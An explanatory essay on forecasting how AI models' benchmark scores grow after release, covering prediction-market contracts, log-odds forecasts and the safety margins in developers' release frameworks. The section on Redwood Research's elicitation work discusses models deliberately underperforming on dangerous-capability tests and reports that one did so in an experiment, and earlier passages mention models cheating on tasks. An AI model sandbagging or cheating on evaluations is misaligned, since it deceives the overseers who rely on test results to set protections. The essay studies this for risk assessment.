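Polymarket and Kalshi also offer contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month or year. These usually pay out according to the ranking on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. LMArena can adjust its scores for style, because voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings sometimes put different companies first, so the payout can depend on which ranking the contract uses.

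On Metaculus, people compete for accuracy instead of trading. Typical questions ask for the highest score on a benchmark by a given date, or the date when a model will first pass some threshold. The benchmark's leaderboard or a developer's announcement settles the answer.

Some of the scored forecasts have been much too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July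 2025. These questions aren't independent tests, because they all concern the same rapid advance, but they show that skilled forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction.

Much of the surprise in the MATH result came from improving an existing model. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, scored 8.8% on MATH. In June, Google presented Minerva, which it had made by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per question and 50.3% when it took the most common of many answers. By the definition used here, PaLM's eventual capability rose by more than 41 points in three months. Steinhardt's question covered the best score by any model, so the forecasts didn't show whether people expected a better base model or better use of an old one.

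Most AI questions have the same limitation because they are about the best result from any model, and new models usually set the records. Questions that name a model are usually about its release date or its launch score on some test. Hardly any are about what people will achieve with a released snapshot a year later.

Existing markets do provide an upper limit. If a particular snapshot reaches 60% on a benchmark, then some model has reached 60%, so

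P(this snapshot reaches 60% by date T) ≤ P(any model reaches 60% by date T)

If a contract that pays $1 if any model succeeds by T costs 30 cents, a forecaster shouldn't give the single snapshot more than a 30% chance under the same rules. But when several stronger models are due before T, the price will be close to $1, so this limit is useless.

### A contract on a single snapshot

A contract on eventual capability has to fix the snapshot, the date and the budget. Suppose a snapshot W scores 48% at launch on a benchmark with 500 unpublished tasks. The contract could read as follows:

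> This contract pays $1 if the benchmark's organisers verify a score of at least 60% with snapshot W within twelve months of W's release, and nothing otherwise. Versions fine-tuned from W count, but later snapshots sold under the same product name do not. Entrants may use any prompts, tools and scaffold, but no other AI model may help while W is working on the tasks. A run may cost at most $10 per task at the token prices on W's release date, including failed attempts and the cost of choosing between answers, but not the cost of fine-tuning. The organisers run each entry three times and take the average. A task on which the model cheats counts as failed. If the developer withdraws W, the best score verified by then decides the payout.

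The second rule stops people from building a scaffold that passes the work to a newer model. Newer models may still write the scaffold or the training data beforehand, as they have done for older models in several experiments. The third rule keeps the question the same if the developer later cuts its prices.

Selling the same contract at several thresholds would produce a probability distribution for the final score. If the contracts for 50%, 60% and 70% cost 90, 55 and 20 cents, traders see a 35% chance of a final score between 60% and 70%. If that probability is spread evenly across the range, the median forecast is about 61%, 13 points above the launch score.

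The most likely problem is that nobody tries. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model can score 60%, but only a 50% chance that anyone able to get that score from it will do the work and enter. The contract should then cost 35 cents, and a reader could mistake a lack of interest for a limit of the model. Three runs at the full budget would cost $15,000, far more than anyone could win in a market the size of the one on *Ready or Not 2*. A sponsor could pay for the tests and attract entrants by offering a prize for the best entry.

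If no one will pay for tests, a second method from Court and colleagues, Guess of Guesses, could at least collect opinions. Participants try to guess the median of everyone else's guesses, so the organisers can reward them without waiting for the outcome. For films more than six months from release, these guesses explained almost 70% of the variation in box-office results. But the method rewards people for agreeing with one another, even when they are all wrong.

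Traders may also disagree about the result. Even simple film contracts can contain mistakes. The rules for the *Ready or Not 2* contract give the weekend as 13 to 15 March in one sentence and 27 to 29 March in another. AI scores are much easier to dispute. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. A contract on an AI score therefore needs a published definition of cheating, a named person or group to apply it, and a rule for tasks that turn out to be faulty.

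Insider trading is harder to prevent in AI markets than on HSX, which stops trading at 10 a.m. Pacific time on a film's opening Friday so that nobody can profit from early ticket sales. AI contracts have no equivalent cutoff, because a developer's engineers may know that a new scaffold works for weeks before they announce it. Regulators and employers have started to act on insider trading in prediction markets generally. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) reports that the CFTC issued a warning in February 2026 and brought its first insider case over event contracts in April. A.V. Club's *Hollywood cracking down on industry insiders betting on Kalshi, Polymarket* (2026) reports that film companies are telling staff not to bet on casting, release dates or studio earnings.

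Barring the developer's staff from trading would make the market fairer but would also remove the people who know most about the model. An outside team that has privately reached 65% could buy the contract cheaply, submit its entry and collect the payout, which would reward it for useful work. But it could also bet against the contract and keep its method secret until the deadline. To discourage this, the prize for a successful entry would have to exceed what a team could earn by staying silent.

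## Can a launch score be turned into a forecast of later performance?

Box-office formulas work because forecasters have early and final figures for hundreds of films, and the relationship between the two is fairly steady. A similar formula for AI models would need a launch score and a later best score for many old snapshots, but few such pairs exist. A best score also doesn't accumulate the way ticket sales do. Researchers and hobbyists have still tried several ways to forecast AI test results, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

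### A sum and a maximum

A launch score only sets a minimum for a model's eventual capability, which is the highest score anyone gets with it. A later score replaces the launch score if it is higher and otherwise changes nothing. A film's final gross can be forecast by applying a multiplier to its opening weekend because the gross is a sum that includes that weekend, whereas a launch score isn't a fraction of eventual capability.

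Suppose n teams each build a scaffold for the same snapshot, and their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The chance that every score is below some level x, measured in standard deviations above the average, is

P(best ≤ x) = Φ(x)ⁿ

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the expected best score and an invented example in which the teams' scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points.

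| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 66% |

The gain over the launch score depends on how good the launch scaffold was. If the developer's own scaffold scored 58%, a thousand later attempts would raise the record by about 8 points. If an evaluator used a basic scaffold that scored 45%, the same attempts would raise it by about 21 points.

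The forecaster also needs to know how much results vary between attempts, which a single launch score can't show. Testing the snapshot with five or six scaffolds at launch would give a rough estimate. Films are easier to forecast in this respect, because millions of people buy tickets and no single purchase matters much. But a benchmark record can depend on one team, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did on CodeStory.

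Real attempts aren't independent, because people copy the best method so far and improve it, and an idea like chain-of-thought prompting can raise everyone's scores at once. The table shows only what happens when more people try existing kinds of methods.

### Few cases, changing methods and uneven attention

Only a handful of AI snapshots have both a published launch score and a serious later attempt on the same benchmark, whereas Simonoff and Sparrow fitted their formula to 311 films and Szabo and Huberman followed 7,146 videos. Some launch measurements are also missing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

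Old cases also go out of date faster in AI than in film. Simonoff and Sparrow's formula, based on films from 1998, worked for most of the early 1999 films they tried it on. A 2026 AI model's launch score may already include a gain that users got from a 2023 model.

Play counts for a song or video measure attention directly, so doubling the audience roughly doubles the plays. Attention to a model instead leads people to make more attempts with it, and doubling those from 100 to 200 raises the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1.2 points in the example.

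Large differences in attention still affect scores. If two snapshots are equally capable but the early leader attracts 1,000 attempts and the other only 10, the leader should end up about 8 points ahead, and people would mistake the effect of the extra attempts for a difference in capability.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point gain on one benchmark may be much harder to achieve than a 10-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has four steps:

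1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from published papers. Often they could calculate only a lower bound for the gain. For example, when a second model picked the best of 100 answers from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, that version did better on school mathematics than the one with 175 billion. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 26.

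For other techniques, the gain was estimated from a curve of score against compute. On one mathematics test, a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, and a better way to train the model that picks the answers added 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better training method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
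|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
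| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. This supports the view that outsiders can improve a model substantially at low cost, though the individual numbers are rough.

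The gain can be enormous simply because extra training compute barely helps. On the MATH benchmark, the logarithmic curve gives a gain of 1.2 million for the fine-tuning and majority voting used in Google's Minerva. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that inventors may choose benchmarks that make their technique look good, that the gain can change with model size, and that two of their 13 estimates compare models from different families.

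They expect diminishing returns when people combine techniques, so two tenfold gains probably don't make a hundredfold gain. Few studies in their data measured techniques both separately and together, so a forecaster has no reliable way to estimate the combined gain.

Using these values on a current model would also count many gains twice, because the comparisons mostly start from a plain model, while today's launch scores already include many of the same techniques. To turn a gain into a score, a forecaster also needs to know how much the benchmark score rises with training compute, which developers of leading models rarely disclose. If the score rose by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain equivalent to five times the compute would add about 10 points.

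None of this shows how quickly the gains arrive. SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, tried to extend the work of Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time, to estimate how much more dangerous a model could become after someone published or stole its weights. It produced only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It called for experiments on how well techniques combine, and for tests that measure performance on dangerous tasks directly instead of inferring it from compute.

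### From release date to rating to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues avoided training compute by starting from a model's release date. Their forecast has two steps. They fitted a straight line to the LMArena ratings of the best models over time. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(e₁ × rating + f)))

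The constants c, d, e₁ and f come from past models. The straight line uses only models that set a record when they came out, while the curve uses all models with scores.

They chose this method after testing six on 38 older models, fitting each method on earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the rating as an intermediate step reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks reduced it slightly further, to 8.2, but new models often lack those results. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the tests couldn't show how well the method would work much further ahead.

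*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used 17 models, all run with the paper's own simple scaffold, and the high forecast added the best public results. For January 2026, the low forecast was 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the high forecast was 87%. The strongest model by then was Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic reported 80.9% in November 2025. mini-SWE-agent is a good comparison for the simple scaffold because it gives the model little more than a command line. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists 77.8% for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent in February 2026, and its *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* lists 76.2% in April.

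| Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 76% to 78% | 22 to 24 points too low |
| High | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The high forecast did fairly well, with a smaller error than the method's typical error on older models. People who took a forecasting survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April.

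The low forecast missed badly, partly because the models changed. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models became common, and they warned that this might make the results too conservative. Their scaffold's 50-message limit may also have lowered the scores.

The errors matter most for the elicitation gap. The two forecasts implied that good elicitation would add 33 points in January 2026, but for Opus 4.5, the results from a simple scaffold and from Anthropic differed by only 3 to 5 points. More elaborate scaffolds from other groups didn't clearly beat the simple one, with one scoring 77.1% and another 74.6% in the April table. The gap between 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a poor guide to a model released a year later.

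The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, were 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this gap was smaller because people had worked much less on eliciting hacking ability. A small gap in past results may therefore mean that few people have tried to elicit the ability being tested.

Most forecasts of AI benchmarks predict how well the best model available on a future date will score, so even a perfect one wouldn't show how much a single snapshot's score could rise.

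### Do rankings last longer than scores?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which will be better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings are easier to predict than scores when the scaffold is new. The study tried to predict each system's full result from a subset of the tasks, using results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

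When each system's score was predicted from the others, the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order and explained 90% of the variation in scores. When every system that used a particular scaffold was left out and predicted from the rest, the rank correlation fell only to 0.92, but the predictions explained just 65% of the variation. About nine in ten pairs of systems were still in the right order. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every system, yet the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

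A new scaffold can raise or lower many scores by a similar amount, which makes predictions of the scores inaccurate but doesn't change their order. However, each system in this study combined a model with a scaffold, and kept the same scaffold on the subset and the full benchmark. Ndzomga therefore didn't test whether two models keep their order when both move to a new scaffold, which a forecaster needs to know.

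Direct comparisons are less encouraging. The February table from Wizwand has scores for six models with both SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% |

Opus 4.5 ranks first of the six models on both scaffolds, but Sonnet 4.5 drops from second to last and Qwen3-Coder-Next rises from last to second. The rank correlation between the scaffolds is about −0.1, which is no better than chance. Ndzomga's systems ranged from very weak to very strong, so most pairs were easy to put in order. But five of these six models score within 6 points of one another on either scaffold, and sampling error alone is about 2 points per score.

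The leading model can also change from one test setup to another. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but when CAIS ran both with the Terminus 2 scaffold, Opus led 56.7% to 50.5%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar case from a smaller test, in which GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one scaffold and finished last of three models on another. That test had only 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, so the largest change it found for any model, 0.267, is about four tasks.

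A large lead at launch is some evidence of a lasting lead, but a lead of 3 or 4 points may disappear when people use a different scaffold.

### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon

Forecasters can also use launch scores on several benchmarks to predict the result of another test. In February 2026, before METR had published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, an online forum contributor tried to predict them. Predicting another test result is easier than forecasting eventual capability, because it doesn't require guessing about methods that people haven't invented yet.

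He started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. A simple version is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Each model has a capability *θ*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a number *a* that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's available scores are enough to estimate *θ*, even if it hasn't taken every benchmark. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the index, then fitted a line relating *θ* to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for eight earlier models.

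The formula gave Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon than the forecaster believed, mainly because the model scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. He suspected that companies publish the benchmarks on which their models do best, so he used his own judgement to lower the estimate. He had also asked his social media followers for their predictions.

| Model | Followers' average | Forecaster's guess | METR's later figure |
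|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours |

His guess was 27% too low for Opus and 42% too high for Codex. He expected the two to be almost equal, but METR's figure for Opus is about twice as long as its figure for Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Its results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, and refitting the index moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, though neither model had changed. The third model's data had made the forecast worse, which shows how fragile an estimate from three or four launch scores can be.

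METR's figure is also uncertain. METR had fitted its curves with a term that made them too shallow, and correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. If the lower figure is used, the forecaster's guess of 8.7 hours was too high, not too low.

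The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. If METR counts Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the curve. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, puts Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours.

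A later attempt couldn't be scored. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses Anthropic's internal version of the same index. Its writer had predicted an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours for the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, but it tested an early version from before the launch. The prediction later fell to 4.6 hours when Anthropic recalculated the index, apparently with 11 tests instead of 25.

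### A forecast in log-odds

The most direct method takes the gains that people made with older snapshots and applies them to a new launch score. Percentage points are a poor unit for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 49.0% to 62.2%, or 13.2 points, and adding 13.2 points to a launch score of 90% gives an impossible 103%. Log-odds avoid the problem. For a success rate p,

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the way back is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). A score of 49.0% has log-odds of −0.04, and 62.2% has log-odds of 0.50, so the gain is 0.54. Adding 0.54 turns a launch score of 90% into 94%, and one of 10% into 16%.

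The forecast is then

L(later) = L(launch) + typical gain + noise

This is Szabo and Huberman's rule for videos, with log-odds in place of the logarithm of views, but there are far fewer cases for estimating the typical gain and the noise. The table has five snapshots, all tested on coding benchmarks. Each launch score comes from the developer, and each later score is the best third-party result in the sources discussed so far.

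| Snapshot | Benchmark | Launch score | Best later score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% | 62.2% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.4% | 76.8% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% | 56.7% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 79.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 54.7% | 0 |

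The last two gains are zero, not negative, because the launch score remains the record when nobody beats it.

Suppose a new coding model scores 60% at launch with its developer's scaffold, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Adding the median gain in the table, 0.13, gives a forecast of 63%. The smallest gain leaves the score at 60%, and the largest raises it to 72%. If the new model were drawn at random from the same population as these five, the chance of its gain exceeding all of theirs would be at most one in six, so the range from 60% to 72% would contain the result at least 83% of the time. A 95% range of this kind would need 19 past cases.

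The five are not a random sample, so even the 83% is optimistic. The first two gains are records from a popular leaderboard that many teams tried to top. The other three come from comparisons of a few existing scaffolds, and a determined team might have done better. Four of the five models are from Anthropic, and the gains may depend on the company. Starace found that on harder GAIA questions, splitting the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct for Claude models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The cases also cover different periods and budgets, so the forecast has no precise date or spending limit.

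Forecasts based on the most famous case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been much worse. Adding its 0.54 to the other four launch scores would have given predictions of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, 66% for Opus 4.6, 88% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5.4. All four are 5 to 12 points too high, though further work on the newer models could still narrow the difference.

The past cases used for a forecast must also have launch scores measured in a similar way to the new model's. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, a log-odds gain of 1.40, but its first score was measured with a minimal interface. The new coding model's launch score was measured with its developer's own scaffold. Including the GPT-5.6 Sol case would raise the top of the new model's forecast range from 72% to 86%.

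The log-odds formula is unreliable at both ends of the scale. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, the highest legitimate score is about 95%, so the formula will overestimate gains near the top. A score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite gain can raise it. Claude Mythos Preview's first checkpoint never finished the "Cooling Tower" range within the allowed budget. From that result alone, the formula would predict that no one would ever finish it with those weights, even though ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

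## How do release decisions allow for later gains?

A developer that can't forecast later gains precisely can allow for them by keeping a safety margin, the distance between a model's measured score and the score at which it would be dangerous. If the expected gain is at least as large as this margin, the developer applies stronger protections before anyone has demonstrated the danger. These include filters that block harmful requests, tighter security around the weights and limits on who may use the model.

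### How wide should the margin be?

The margin has to last until the developer can next do something about the risk. That means the time until the next test, plus the time it takes to install protections after a bad result. Stronger protections are needed now if

S + G(t + r) ≥ D

Here S is the measured score, D is the danger threshold, t is the number of months until the next test, and r is the number of months needed to install protections. G(x) is a cautious estimate of the gain over x months. It should be higher than the median forecast, which would be too low about half the time.

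In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous once it scores 60% on a hacking test, a new snapshot scores 45%, and protections take one month to install.

| Release plan | Months to cover | Cautious gain | Projected score | Launch score that calls for protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, next test in 2 months | 3 | 8 points | 53% | 52% |
| Closed model, next test in 5 months | 6 | 12 points | 57% | 48% |
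| Closed model, next test in 11 months | 12 | 17 points | 62% | 43% |
| Published weights | 36 | 28 points | 73% | 32% |

A developer can release this snapshot with its usual protections if it tests again within five months, but it needs stronger protections from the start if it waits eleven months.

Published weights need the widest margin because the developer can't recall them if a later test finds more capability than expected. The estimate has to cover the whole time people are likely to use the weights, assumed here to be three years, and account for fine-tuning by anyone. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect copies that people run themselves.

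The measured score also needs a margin for sampling error. With 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a cautious evaluator would add about 8 points, as much as three months of later gains in the example.

### What the current rules require

Four documents show how developers and regulators deal with later gains: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of them quantifies these gains.

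| Document | What triggers a new assessment | How later gains count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3 to 6 months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | Regular reports cover every released model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a major change such as publishing weights | Each round of tests gives only a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular testing | An alert threshold sits below the danger threshold |
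| EU code | Six months for a company's most capable models, or a material change | Companies must include a safety margin |

Anthropic used to set fixed intervals for retesting its models. Its 2023 policy required new tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024, it changed the interval to six months' worth of accumulated elicitation methods, measured in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the extra time had improved the elicitation. A longer interval would avoid rushed work, but it also gives outsiders more time to improve on the results.

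The 2023 policy also included a buffer. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in training methods. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. Some tests had also lacked chain-of-thought prompting or a choice among several answers. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, leaving out one of those techniques might have used up the whole buffer on some benchmarks. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

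The current policy replaces the test schedule with Risk Reports. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and includes the evidence about their capabilities, so old snapshots come up for review at least twice a year. But the rules don't require Anthropic to repeat old tests with the latest scaffolds, so it can meet the deadline with results that no longer reflect what people can do with a model.

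A margin also matters only if crossing it forces someone to act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep up with attackers but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers continually adapt.

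OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model that reaches "High" can't be deployed until protections sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs protections even during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI plans frequent inexpensive tests and rarer, more rigorous ones. The tests are supposed to match what a capable attacker could do with the best available scaffolds, and with fine-tuning if the company will publish the weights. OpenAI then uses judgement to account for the remaining uncertainty.

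OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused work on the model. Its *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reports that further tests had put Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI thus applied a safety margin by acting on the possibility of danger before confirming it.

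New snapshots get their own assessment. OpenAI assessed the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna separately from the July versions, which remained in use in Codex. It treated the new versions as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. Once a developer treats a model as High, further gains matter to release decisions only if they could take it to Critical.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes one review when a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. Both reviews coincide with wider access, but better elicitation can arrive long after the second.

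Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest match to the formula above. The company sets them low enough that a model shouldn't go from the alert threshold to the danger threshold before the next test. Its first framework, from 2024, called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the 2025 versions dropped both figures. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the danger threshold. Google sped up its work on protections because it thought revisions over the following months might reach the danger threshold. The margin between the two thresholds was therefore meant to cover new snapshots of the model as well as better use of the old one.

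The EU code gives the most explicit reasons for a margin: capability improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Because of the last reason, developers would benefit from keeping the kind of record that forecasters currently lack. Under the code, companies should also match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and update their reports if further training, new tools or more computation at run time materially changes a model's capabilities.

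A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, but it may not know whether they have unless it tests the model again.

### When elicitation can set a limit on risk

A margin is useful only if the measured score is a reasonable guide to what attackers could achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, examines when a developer can justify that assumption. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the model to perform as well as possible on the test, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

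The developer uses a red team, a group of people who try to make the model do dangerous things, to stand in for attackers. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result should be at least as high as theirs. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled. The argument works for what he calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and everything around it stay the same.

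After release, people publish better scaffolds and training methods, which a lone attacker can use without the skill to invent them. The red team from launch week is then competing with the whole research community, and Clymer doubts that a developer could find any team to match that community's work. The limit was valid for the methods of launch week and becomes less reliable as methods improve.

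He suggests that developers either forecast the improvements or repeat the tests as methods change, treating each interval as a new stationary deployment. A red team that tests again next year can keep up with attackers because it can use the same published methods. But repeating the tests works only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still restrict it. If the weights have been published, the developer could discover a problem and be unable to fix it, so forecasting is the only option left.

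Clymer also considers models that deliberately do badly on tests. Fine-tuning a model on dangerous tasks should remove this behaviour if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only on a task about secretly cooperating with other models, and that task is in the test half, training would not correct the behaviour and the low score would look like a lack of ability.

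When Clymer wrote this, he didn't think models could underperform in such a targeted way. That is less reassuring now that models often recognise tests and one has deliberately failed a test in an experiment. He accepts that fine-tuning may not remove all underperformance, as long as the safety margin is wide enough to cover what remains.

METR has also argued since early 2025 that testing before release isn't sufficient by itself, partly because a developer can use a model internally, or thieves can steal its weights, well before the public gets access. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that any margin they use is sufficient given further elicitation and the passage of time. Evaluators would need a forecast to support that declaration.

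### The case against wide margins

Too wide a margin delays useful models or restricts them for no benefit. This matters especially for hacking, where the ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender fix it first. Protections can also use a lot of computation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computation they need.

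The data for setting any margin are also poor. The five coding cases in the previous section support only a rough forecast for ordinary programming, and nobody has a comparable record for biological weapons. A developer that sets a margin of 15 points may have chosen that number only because it sounds careful.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise margin, but they don't justify having none. Releasing a model that is 1 point below the threshold assumes that later gains will be almost zero, and the data don't support that forecast either. How much caution is reasonable depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that the model crosses the threshold before the next test, H is the resulting harm and K is the cost of protections that would prevent it, the protections are worth having when

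p × H > K

Suppose the protections cost $10 million. They are worthwhile against a $500 million harm if its chance is above 2%, but against a $20 million harm only if its chance is above 50%. A developer could therefore use a wide margin for biological weapons and almost none for minor fraud, even with the same forecast of later gains.

Some companies make large sacrifices for safety. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a general halt to development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because AI's benefits are so large.

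### Ways to need a smaller margin

Developers can rely less on forecasts if they find out about gains sooner or keep the ability to respond. Staged access does both. The developer first gives the model to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, then widens access if nothing alarming turns up, and can stop at any point. But a small group will miss things that a large public would find. In the earlier example of independent attempts, a trial in which ten teams found nothing alarming would still leave an 8-point gain for a thousand teams to find.

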